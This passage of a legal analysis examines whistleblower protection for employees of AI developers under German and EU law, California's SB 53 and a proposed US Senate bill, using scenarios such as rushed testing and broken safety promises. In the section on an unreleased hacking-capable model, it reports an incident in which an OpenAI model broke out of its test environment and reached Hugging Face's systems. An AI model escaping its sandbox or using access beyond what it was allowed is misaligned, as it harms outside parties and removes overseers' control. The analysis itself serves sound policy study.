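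A small developer that wants to hear of problems first can voluntarily set up an internal office or pay a law firm to run one. The Act does not expressly settle whether a message to such an office counts as an internal report, but it would make little sense to deny protection to someone who used the channel her employer offered.

### When the parent company runs the reporting office

American laboratories usually handle compliance at their headquarters. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for instance, makes its Compliance team the impartial function that oversees reports under EU whistleblower law. Can a laboratory's German subsidiary with 50 or more workers rely on a reporting office in San Francisco?

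§ 14(1) HinSchG allows an employer to entrust its internal reporting office to a "third party" but does not mention corporate groups. The German government explained in its reasons for the 2022 bill that the third party can be another company in the same group. It relied on the company law principle that a parent and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, which makes the parent as much a third party to the subsidiary as an outside law firm. The subsidiary still has to remedy any breach itself, and its staff must be able to report in their usual working language.

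In June 2021, while the member states were still drafting their laws, the European Commission rejected in written statements the view that a corporate group can pool its reporting channels by treating the parent company as a third party. It argued that the Directive requires every legal entity with 50 or more workers to set up a channel, and that Article 8(6) allows only entities with up to 249 workers to share resources. This exception would be largely pointless if any group could pool its channels through the parent. The Directive's preamble gives platform providers, lawyers, auditors and employee representatives as examples of third parties, but not parent companies. The Commission also wanted channels to be close to the people who use them, and accepted a central channel only in addition to the local one.

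| Workers at the German subsidiary | German law | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | No internal office required | No internal office required |
| 50 to 249 | The parent may run the office | The subsidiary needs its own channel but can use the parent's resources for investigations |
| 250 or more | The parent may run the office | The subsidiary needs its own channel and its own staff to handle reports |

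The structure of the Directive favours the Commission's argument. The German government has a practical point, since a central office can afford trained investigators and is further from the local manager whom a report may concern. That distance may help when a car company's headquarters reviews a report about one factory. In an AI laboratory, however, the leadership at headquarters usually decides which tests a model must pass and when to release it, so an engineer in Germany who reports a skipped test to headquarters in San Francisco may be writing to colleagues of the people who skipped it.

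An employee can report without resolving this dispute, because the German statute allows the arrangement and a labour court would be unlikely to refuse her protection for using the only internal office her employer had named. If the Court of Justice adopted the Commission's reading, Germany would have to change its law and large subsidiaries would need their own offices. An employee who distrusts the central office can already go straight to an authority.

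An American laboratory can also employ people in Germany directly, without a German subsidiary. The employer is then the American company, which may have thousands of staff worldwide but only fifteen in Germany. The HinSchG does not specify whether staff abroad count towards the 50-employee threshold. For general dismissal protection, the Federal Labour Court has counted only staff in Germany. Nine people in a Berlin office can therefore lack this general protection even if their employer is one of the world's largest AI developers, which makes them more reliant on the HinSchG.

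### Three people in Germany and California

Neither the Directive nor the HinSchG contains a rule on how far its protection reaches across borders. That depends mainly on the EU's Rome I Regulation, which determines which country's law governs a contract. Article 8 lets employer and employee choose the law, but their choice cannot deprive the employee of protection that the law of the country where she habitually works does not allow her to waive by contract.

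| Who reports the breach | Law that governs her dismissal | Does the HinSchG protect her? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker in Germany on a German contract | German law | Yes | Practically certain |
| A worker in Germany on a US contract | The chosen US law, plus Germany's mandatory protection | Yes | Very likely if she normally works in Germany |
| A worker in California on a US contract | California and US federal law | No | Very likely, though no known ruling confirms it |

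**The German contract.** The first worker can sue in a German labour court whether or not an American company owns her employer, and whether she reports to the Federal reporting office or to the AI Office.

**The US contract in Germany.** The second worker lives in Berlin, and her contract with the American company provides for Californian law. Employees cannot waive the HinSchG's ban on retaliation, so it applies on top of Californian law, which usually lets employers dismiss workers at any time without a reason. Koivula and Koch also consider people in the EU with non-EU contracts covered. They give no legal basis, but Rome I provides one.

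She can also sue in Germany, because another EU regulation, Brussels Ia, lets employees sue where they habitually work, even if the employer is based outside the EU. A clause requiring private arbitration of all disputes in California would be unlikely to stop her, because German law allows almost no such clauses in employment contracts.

Her position is weaker if Germany is not her habitual place of work. A researcher from San Francisco who spends three months in the Berlin office normally remains under Californian law. A court can also apply another country's law if the employment as a whole is clearly more closely connected with that country, for example because the employee pays tax and social security there. It is harder to determine which law applies to people who divide their time evenly between two offices.

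**The worker in California.** The third worker discovers that her company left a failed safety test out of the documentation for a model it sells in Europe. The AI Act binds the company wherever it is based, so the AI Office can act on her report. If the company dismissed her, a Californian court would apply its own law. The Directive requires member states to prohibit retaliation, but they do not regulate employment between a Californian company and its staff in California. Koivula and Koch consider people outside the EU covered only if they have an EU employment contract.

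Californian law may partly help her. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. The act prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks when they report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

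This list does not include a breach of the AI Act in itself. SB 53 also protects reports to California's Attorney General and to federal authorities, but not reports to the AI Office in Brussels. The worker would therefore be safer if she also sent the facts to the Attorney General and explained how they breach SB 53, for example by showing that the company made a misleading public statement about its safety testing. If the omission breaches only the AI Act, she may have no statutory protection anywhere.

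This gap is serious for the AI Office because much of the work on the most capable models takes place in the United States. Many of the people who could tell the Office about breaches are therefore not covered by the EU's whistleblower protection. The Office can offer them only confidentiality, which was also all it could offer people in Europe before August 2026.

### What confidentiality agreements can forbid

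AI developers protect training methods, test results and model weights with confidentiality agreements that cover almost everything employees see. Under § 6 HinSchG, whistleblowers may reveal such information only to a competent reporting office, unless the Act also allows them to go public.

Suppose an engineer is unsure whether a test result shows a breach and sends the full report to a friend at a university for a second opinion. § 6 does not cover this disclosure, even if the friend is the best expert in the field and the engineer later makes a valid report. She should ask her question without the confidential details. AIWI's Third Opinion service puts such questions to independent experts anonymously.

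An engineer who sends a trade secret to the AI Office has to rely on the general immunity in § 35, because the AI Office is not one of the reporting offices that § 6 refers to. The result should be the same as under § 6.

§ 6 also requires the staff of a German reporting office to keep contractual secrets, but only once they know that a confidentiality agreement exists. A whistleblower should therefore mention the agreement in her report, especially if she attaches documents. This protects the company's legitimate secrets and makes it harder to accuse her of carelessness.

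Under § 39, agreements that restrict whistleblowers' rights under the Act are void. An employer therefore cannot enforce a clause that requires staff to get its permission before contacting an authority. The clause can remain valid for everything else, so an engineer who sells the company's training code to a competitor cannot rely on § 39.

If a disclosure falls outside the HinSchG, the trade-secrets act of 2019 (Gesetz zum Schutz von Geschäftsgeheimnissen) matters. It protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known, provided the company takes appropriate steps to keep it secret and has a legitimate interest in doing so. A company can demand that someone stop disclosing a trade secret, claim damages, and in some cases have the person prosecuted.

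Under § 5, the trade-secrets act exempts disclosures that reveal an unlawful act or "other misconduct" if they are suited to protecting the general public interest. It goes further than the HinSchG because the misconduct need not be illegal. But it protects the person much less, because it only blocks claims over the secret itself. It neither forbids the employer to dismiss the person nor shifts the burden of proof.

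Ordinary contract law limits secrecy clauses too. In October 2024 the Federal Labour Court held that a standard clause could not require an employee to keep all of his employer's internal affairs secret indefinitely after he left. Such "catch-all" clauses are common, so a former employee's clause in Germany may have been invalid from the start. But she would need to be confident of that before speaking, and the trade-secrets act would still apply to genuine secrets.

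### OpenAI's exit terms and vested shares

Employees at AI developers often receive part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earn, or "vest", over several years. Until 2024, OpenAI let departing employees keep their vested equity only if they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. This put more pressure on them than the threat of a lawsuit. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, the requirement became public in May 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and OpenAI has since dropped it.

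According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly two million dollars in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong ban on criticising the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its terms. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the law had offered him little protection.

German law would not have governed his departure from an American company in the United States. But if a laboratory offered the same terms to a researcher at its German subsidiary today, the outcome would depend on what she wanted to say and to whom.

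If she signs and then tells the AI Office that the company never carried out the adversarial tests required by Article 55 of the AI Act, § 39 voids her promise not to criticise the company to the extent that it would prevent this report. If the company cancels her shares because of the report, that is retaliation, because the Act protects former staff like her and the shares are part of what she earned through her work.

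If she wants to tell a newspaper that the company is moving too fast, § 39 does not help her, because the HinSchG gives her no right to say so and the agreement therefore restricts no right under the Act. Kokotajlo's case was closer to this one, because he wanted to be free to warn the public about the technology and did not need to accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular law. In Germany, he would have had to argue that the clause was an unfair standard term or restricted his freedom of expression too severely.

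If she refuses to sign and loses her shares before she has reported anything, the ban on retaliation is of little use, because the company was not reacting to a report. She could argue that the condition itself is void under § 39, since it takes away her shares if she keeps her right to report. This argument is reasonable when the terms contain no exception for reports to authorities. It is weaker when they contain one, and a company can easily add such an exception.

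### Can German law reach American shares?

The German subsidiary pays the salary, but the shares usually come from the American parent under a separate agreement that specifies US law. The Federal Labour Court has long treated share options from a parent company as a separate contract, so employees generally have to claim them from the parent. Rome I's protection for employment contracts may therefore not extend to the shares.

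This also limits the usefulness of a more recent ruling. In March 2025 the Federal Labour Court held that a company's standard terms could not cancel an employee's vested virtual options, which promise a payment tied to the company's value, merely because he had resigned. The court regarded the options as pay for work he had already done. That reasoning would fit OpenAI's former terms well, but German law governed the case, and a court applying Delaware or California law to the shares could not simply adopt it.

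§ 37 HinSchG offers another route because it makes "whoever caused" the retaliation liable for the damage, not only the employer. If the parent cancels shares worth two million dollars because a researcher in Berlin wrote to the AI Office, she can argue that the parent retaliated against her and owes her that sum, whichever law governs the share agreement. She may also have a claim against the German subsidiary if its managers asked for the cancellation.

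Her argument is plausible, but no court is known to have decided such a case. A German court would first have to find that it has jurisdiction over the parent and that German law governs the claim. She would then have to prove what her shares were worth, which is difficult if the company is not listed on a stock exchange. If the parent refused to pay and had no assets in Europe, she would also need an American court to enforce the judgment. A claim against the subsidiary would avoid this enforcement problem.

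The HinSchG therefore probably stops a laboratory from enforcing a reporting ban against its staff in Germany, but it protects their American shares much less reliably. An employee whose wealth is mostly in such shares has good reason to get legal advice on the share agreement before she reports, because she may lose more in shares than in salary.

### What the companies publish

Employees usually look at their company's own policy before they look at a statute. Two organisations assess these policies from outside. AIWI's campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, sorts companies by how much they disclose:

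- At level 0, a company discloses only that it has a policy or a hotline.
- At level 1, it publishes the whole policy, including who can report what, how investigations work and which rights employees have.
- At level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share of anonymous ones and complaints about retaliation.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also assesses the content of the policies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rates each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, which cover reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system and AI-specific rules. FLI took most of these points from the Directive and two international guidelines. The earlier scores in this table come from FLI's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

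| Company | Has it published a whistleblowing policy? | Score, November 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, but only for breaches of its own safety policy | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, only related documents | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | No, only a code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
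| Mistral | No | Not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |

FLI gave no points where it had no information, so a low score can mean either a bad policy or an undisclosed one. Mistral states that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy. It is a French company, so France's whistleblower law applies to it regardless. Google and Meta scored well partly because they answered FLI's questionnaire, and outsiders cannot check those answers against a published policy.

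The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. FLI gave OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes a hotline that lets the Compliance team exchange messages with anonymous reporters. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google's. FLI also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no such procedure in the same policy.

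The weakest area was oversight of the reporting system. Every company scored zero for measuring how well its system works, and only Meta scored any points in this area, for staff training. No company had reached AIWI's level 2.

**Anthropic** published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other misconduct falls under internal policies that the company had not published. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. AIWI praised the company for promising to monitor whether the policy works and for publishing it without pressure from a scandal. An engineer in Germany may be able to use this channel to report concerns that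 the HinSchG does not cover.

**OpenAI** first published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced the three-page document with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. The Compliance team aims to confirm receipt of misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It may also ask after 30 to 45 days whether someone has suffered retaliation. Employees may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company.

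AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) concludes that the new policy at least partly addresses eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no clear independence from management and no binding promise that employees could enforce in court. It discussed its findings with OpenAI's leadership, and OpenAI said a revision was already under way. AIWI's review is preliminary and covers only the policy's text.

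OpenAI treats AI safety concerns differently from misconduct. The Compliance team and experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. This may suit a disagreement about how risky a model is. But if an engineer in Germany reports a breach of the AI Act to the internal reporting office, the office must still check whether the report is sound (§ 17 HinSchG), however the company classifies it.

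OpenAI's appendix on the EU could mislead an employee in two ways. First, it applies only in member states where OpenAI has 50 or more employees. That threshold concerns only the duty to set up an internal reporting office, but someone in a smaller office might conclude that EU law does not protect her. Second, the appendix suggests that people may be able to go public if they reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and nobody took appropriate action. Under both the Directive and the HinSchG, an unsuccessful internal report is not enough, so an employee who relied on this wording and then called a newspaper could lose her protection.

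OpenAI's published policy has a supplement for Ireland but none for Germany, so it does not mention the Federal reporting office. A German employer with an internal office must give its staff clear information about the external offices and the relevant EU procedures (§ 13 HinSchG). OpenAI may provide this information elsewhere, but an engineer who has only the published policy has to find the Federal reporting office herself.

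### How companies treat people who speak up

A reporting policy is of little use if employees do not know about it or trust it. Many of the current and former insiders at leading AI companies whom AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One was uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected a report to lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and those who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation may be more distrustful than their colleagues.

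AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they report internally, and cites research in which people who had reported inside their company accounted for over 90 percent of retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so they would make up most of these cases even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones. A better reason for caution in the United States is that some laws there protect only people who have gone to an authority. The HinSchG protects people equally whether they report internally or to an authority.

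FLI's reviewers found that several companies' records did not match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. German law might not have prevented this. If she had met the conditions for going public, § 39 would protect passages that expose a covered breach, but not the many passages in a memoir that are merely embarrassing.

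In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation. In Germany the burden of proof would have shifted to OpenAI only if she had taken her objections to a reporting office and had reasonable grounds to believe they concerned a breach covered by the law. Objecting in a meeting, as senior staff normally do, would not have been enough.

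## Dangers that break no law, and the dispute over widening protection

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his OpenAI shares because he wanted to warn the public about dangers that mostly broke no law. On 4 June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

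The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their models' abilities and the quality of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

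The signatories addressed their demands to companies rather than legislators. They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested pay. They also wanted companies to let staff contact the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation anonymously, and to support open criticism as long as trade secrets stay protected. If other processes had failed, companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. This order is close to the Directive's, but they wanted it to apply to risks as well as breaches.

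Employees in the EU are better off today than in June 2024, because Article 55 of the AI Act now requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An engineer can often connect a serious danger to one of these duties, but this would be difficult in the following three cases.

### An unreleased model that can break into other systems

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment while the company was testing the model's hacking abilities. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An engineer at a German AI developer might foresee a similar incident. Her company's unreleased model is good at finding vulnerabilities, the test environment is connected to the internet, and her manager wants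 to start the tests anyway.

Article 55 does little to help her because the AI Act exempts most research and testing before release. The company has not planned a release, so she can hardly argue that a breach is "very likely". The company may have to notify the European Commission that it is developing a model with systemic risk, but it can do this on time and still leave the test environment online. Consumer law does not apply because nobody has bought anything.

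The HinSchG may cover the engineer's report if it concerns a likely crime. German law punishes unauthorised access to other people's data only if it is intentional, but intent can include recognising a risk and accepting it. She therefore has some grounds to report if she has warned her manager in writing and he goes ahead, but probably none if he sincerely believes that the environment is secure.

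Her best alternative is the human-rights case law, which since Halet can protect reports about lawful conduct. The danger is concrete, she can prove it with test results, and she has already tried to solve the problem internally. If she writes to the AI Office rather than a newspaper, she has a good case, but she would have to argue it without the presumption of retaliation.

### A broken safety promise

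Suppose a company promises on its website that outside experts will test the safeguards of every new model before release. It then releases a model without any outside test because the experts were not available in time.

Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model and mitigate the risks, but thorough tests by its own staff may be enough to comply. An engineer who reports the missing outside test therefore also needs reason to believe that the internal tests were inadequate.

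Consumer law could help her, because both the Directive and the HinSchG cover breaches of the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices. Under these rules, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct if it advertises that it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable. A policy that a company has written only for itself may not count as such a code, but a false statement about how it tested a product can still be misleading. In both cases, the practice must be likely to influence a consumer's decision, such as whether to subscribe.

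"Outside experts test every model" is specific enough to be false, unlike "We take safety seriously." The company can also delete the promise before the release, and then it misleads nobody who subscribes afterwards. The engineer should therefore save a dated copy of the web page.

If she relies on freedom of expression, the promise helps her case, because the company told the public that outside tests were important. She also needs to send only a short message confirming that no outside test took place.

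### A release date that leaves no time for testing

In the third case, managers cut the testing period for a new model from six weeks to six days because a competitor is about to release its own. The team runs every test on its list and documents the results correctly. An engineer believes that six days are far too short to find dangerous behaviour.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation by state-of-the-art methods but sets no minimum testing period. An employee could report a breach if a recognised test needs three weeks and the team ran only a shortened version, but a general impression that the company is rushing is not enough. Consumer law helps only if the company advertises a longer or more thorough test than it carried out.

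The human-rights case law is also least reliable here. Other engineers may consider six days enough, and a court would have to choose between conflicting professional opinions. The release date is also a valuable secret, which the company could lose to its competitor. The engineer would have a better chance if she reported the shortened schedule to an authority and listed the dangers the team had no time to examine.

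### The American bill and the Californian law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bill that would make danger itself a ground for protection. It covers employees and contractors, including former ones, who report any of the following:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a security gap through which someone could steal advanced AI technology
- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

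They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a responsible person at the company. If the employer retaliated, they would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to a federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. If they won, they would get their jobs back, twice their lost wages with interest, and compensation that includes their legal costs. The HinSchG compensates losses only once.

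LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, considers the clause on danger the most important part of the bill because it would not require whistleblowers to identify a breach of law (LawAI). AIWI also supports the bill but wants to delete the words about a failure to respond. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response. An employer could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

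They somewhat overstate the first problem. The bill also protects people who "reasonably believe" they are reporting such a failure, so an employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the employer could still argue that setting up a working group or ordering another test made her belief unreasonable. Without the disputed words, the court would have to examine only the danger.

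Gitau and colleagues also criticise the bill for not protecting people who go public, even when the danger is imminent, and for leaving out researchers at independent organisations who test a company's models without being its contractors. The Directive covers such researchers because they are in contact with the company through their work. European law thus protects a wider group of people than the American bill, although the bill would cover more kinds of concerns.

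Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five senators from both parties, and the House of Representatives has a matching bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the rules their best chance of a vote. In August 2026 they were still a proposal.

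Another draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, contains its own whistleblower rules. It would also restrict state laws on AI for three years, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. Depending on the final wording, employees in California could gain federal protection but lose some of their state protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects reports about dangers, but only if the risk is catastrophic and the person reporting it has a job dealing with safety risks. A programmer who discovers the same danger by chance is not covered. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the report.

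SB 53 deals with broken safety commitments better than EU law does. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a covered employee can report a broken commitment in the framework as a breach of SB 53. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, proposes a similar rule at federal level, under which the bill would also cover employers who fail to follow their internal safety and security protocols. Companies might then write vaguer protocols. California limits this risk by prescribing the subjects that a framework must address.

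### A public-interest test for Germany

Some EU countries already protect reports about lawful conduct, so Germany would not have to copy the American wording. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages compared five of these countries in February 2026. French law covers information about a threat or harm to the public interest, as well as crimes and breaches of EU law. Slovakia covers "anti-social activities", which harm society but are neither crimes nor administrative offences. In Poland, companies can choose to open their internal procedure to reports about breaches of their own rules or ethical standards.

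An engineer at the French developer Mistral may therefore be protected for a report that would give an engineer at a German company no protection under the HinSchG. The three countries' laws are also evidence that the Directive allows such rules.

Two German organisations want Germany to use that room to widen protection. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Novellierung des Hinweisgeberschutzgesetzes* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register that was current in July 2026, calls for the HinSchG to cover "other serious misconduct" as well as breaches of law. It also calls for better protection for public disclosures and a review of the exclusion of national security. Transparency International Deutschland's *Hinweisgeberschutz weiter verbessern* (2024), current in June 2026, goes further and calls for the law to cover every breach of law and all misconduct, serious or not, whose disclosure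 is in the public interest.

Both proposals use the word "misconduct", which fits a broken promise better than a dangerous model. If researchers discover that a model can break into other systems, there is no misconduct unless managers ignore the discovery. Gerdemann avoided this problem in 2022 by proposing the word "wrong", which does not require anyone to be at fault. In its *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*, Whistleblower-Netzwerk describes its aim as a working environment in which people can reveal "dangers to the common good" without harming their careers. That phrase would suit AI developers better than the wording the organisation proposes for the law.

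The table below shows how each rule would probably treat the three cases. No court is known to have applied any of these rules to an AI developer.

| Rule | Unreleased model that can break into other systems | Broken safety promise | Too little time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill | Protected if the company fails to respond to the danger | Protected if the company leaves a specific danger unaddressed | Protected only if she can name a specific danger |
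| SB 53 | Protected only if the risk is catastrophic | Protected if the promise is in a large developer's framework | Protected if the risk is catastrophic or the schedule violates the framework |
| French law | Probably protected | Protected if it threatens the public interest | Uncertain |
| Whistleblower-Netzwerk's proposal | Protected if ignoring the danger is serious misconduct | Probably protected if the promise was important | Uncertain |
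| Transparency's proposal | Protected if ignoring the danger is misconduct | Probably protected | Uncertain |

None of the rules clearly covers the rushed release. An employee can describe the schedule precisely, but under every wording someone must still judge whether the schedule is dangerous.

### The AI Office as a named channel

Koivula and Koch report that in 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs who led the work on the Code of Practice recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. The Office has since opened a whistleblower tool, which accepts information about dangers that break no law. Legislators have not adapted the law to the tool, so the Directive and the HinSchG still protect only people who report breaches.

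Legislators could close this gap by protecting everyone who uses the AI Office's reporting tool for the purposes the Office has defined. An employee could then report a danger to the only authority with the expertise to assess it, without first working out whether the danger is also a breach. The German legislature could also name the AI Office as an external reporting office in the HinSchG, so that an unsuccessful report there would clearly allow her to go public under § 32.

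The drawback is that the AI Office would decide through its website who is protected from dismissal, and it could change the text at any time. A list of dangers in the law itself would be more stable. The Office would also need more than the three people who now receive the reports.

### Support funds and rewards

Protection against dismissal does not pay for a lawyer or replace a salary during a long court case. Transparency International Deutschland wants Germany to adopt the Directive's optional support measures, which include financial and psychological help. Belgium already provides some of this support through its Federal Institute for Human Rights, which offers whistleblowers psychological, technical and legal support and helps with legal costs, according to Koivula and Koch.

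Paying whistleblowers goes further than supporting them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties of more than one million dollars. Koivula and Koch write that the programme has led to over 6.3 billion dollars in monetary sanctions since 2010. This shows that insiders can supply valuable information, but it does not show how much of that information the SEC would have received without rewards.

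Two bills in Congress would create a similar programme for breaches of US export rules, aimed mainly at the smuggling of AI chips to China. Foreigners could also receive rewards, as Cleary Gottlieb notes. If either bill passes, an employee in Germany who learns that her company is passing on restricted chips might be able to claim a reward from the US government.

If the EU paid a whistleblower 10 percent of a 15 million euro fine under the AI Act, the reward would be 1.5 million euros. This is close to what Kokotajlo stood to lose in shares, so a reward could make up for a loss that the HinSchG may not prevent. But people who report lawful dangers would get no reward, because an authority cannot fine a company that has broken no law, so they would need a support fund.

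Critics of rewards fear that people will report for money or wait until the damage and the fine have grown. The SEC's rules reduce the first problem, since a false report leads to no fine and so earns no reward. They do less to discourage waiting. Rewards could also clash with national traditions. French law, for example, does not recognise people as whistleblowers if they are paid directly for their reports.

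### The case for widening protection

Supporters of wider protection argue that regulators depend on inside knowledge and that rules always come late. The AI Act is an example of such a delay, because the EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems even though the systems have not become safer. An employee who discovers in the meantime that a system endangers people has to look for another law that covers the danger.

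Legislators also cannot forbid a danger before they know about it. The people who test a model are usually the first to see a new ability in it. A law that protects only reports about breaches encourages them to report risks that legislators have already recognised, but leaves them exposed when they report new ones. An authority that learned of a new danger early could warn other companies or propose a rule, even if it could not punish anyone.

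The rule on reasonable belief protects an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes that Article 55 covers a danger. If she consults a lawyer and learns that it probably does not, she can no longer rely on this rule, so she has less protection than a colleague who never asked.

### Objections and replies

**A danger test is vague.** Experts disagree about how dangerous today's models are, so an employee could sincerely see a substantial danger in almost any of them. Employers risk fines for retaliation, so both they and their employees need to know which reports are protected. A danger test would take away some of the certainty that the Directive gave employees compared with the older case law.

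Sayidali and colleagues reply that US law has used "substantial and specific danger" for decades to protect federal employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. German judges could learn from these rulings but would not be bound by them, and most of the rulings do not concern technology companies. A better reply is that the Directive already allows people to go public if a breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", so European courts will have to decide what counts as a danger in any case. Legislators could also narrow the test by requiring documented facts and a serious threat to life, health or public security.

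**Secrets could reach competitors or hostile states.** A report about a dangerous ability may explain how to use it. For example, a whistleblower's description of how a model helps to make a virus could help someone else make one, and could show a competitor how the model works. The more people are allowed to reveal such information, the more likely one of them is to make a mistake.

This argument is strong against a broad right to go to the press, but much weaker against reports to an authority that must keep them confidential. The US bill protects only confidential routes of this kind, and even the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted trade secrets protected. Whistleblowers can also prevent theft, which is why the bill covers security gaps. But an authority that collects such reports becomes a target for hackers, so it would need strong security before asking for more.

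In Germany, § 5 HinSchG would pose a further problem because it excludes information about national security, which could include some of the gravest AI dangers, such as attacks on power grids. If the Bundestag added a danger test without changing § 5, the new rule might not cover these dangers.

**The burden falls on companies.** Someone has to examine every report. If the danger is vague, a company's internal reporting office may need technical experts, and the company may have to delay a release. Employers also object, as the industry federation BDI did in 2022, that German law already goes beyond the Directive.

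However, companies with 50 or more workers already have to run an internal office, and about three-quarters of the offices in Pro Honore's survey had received no report in the previous year. A wider scope would cost most of these companies little. It would cost AI developers more, because their employees are more likely to discover new dangers. Legislators could limit the test to the few, mostly large companies that develop models with systemic risk. This would spare small businesses but also exclude dangers from smaller, specialised models.

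**The existing law is barely tested.** Reports about the AI Act have been explicitly protected only since the summer of 2026, and no known court decision concerns such a report. The official evaluation of the HinSchG is also recent, and in August 2025 the Statistisches Bundesamt's *Sie sind gefragt* (2025) invited companies to take an online survey for it. Opponents of wider protection can reasonably ask legislators to wait for results before extending the law.

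Supporters of wider protection can reply that these results will reveal little about lawful dangers, since a survey of companies does not reach employees who kept silent because the law did not cover their concern. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Externe Meldestelle legt Jahresbericht für 2025 vor* (2026) states that reports to the Federal reporting office again rose clearly in 2025, but this figure too covers only people who decided to report. The lack of experience is a better reason for a limited first step than for none. Germany could protect reports about serious AI dangers to authorities, leave the rules on public disclosure unchanged, and review the change after a few years.

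### What Germany and the EU are planning

The German government is currently more interested in cutting companies' duties than adding to them. In early July 2026 the coalition agreed that companies' duties to report information to the state should lapse unless officials can show they are essential. It also wants to abolish a quarter of all documentation duties, according to *Bürokratie-Beweslastumkehr* (Holz, Icks and Wolter 2026). On 2 December 2026 the cabinet agreed on further measures. The civil servants' union federation dbb welcomed the planned cuts because they could also reduce the administration's workload (dbb 2026).

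The reporting duties in these plans concern matters such as statistics and notifications, not reports by whistleblowers. Holz and colleagues do not mention the HinSchG in their account of the agreement. Germany could not abolish the HinSchG's main duties anyway, because the Directive requires internal reporting offices and records of the reports they receive.

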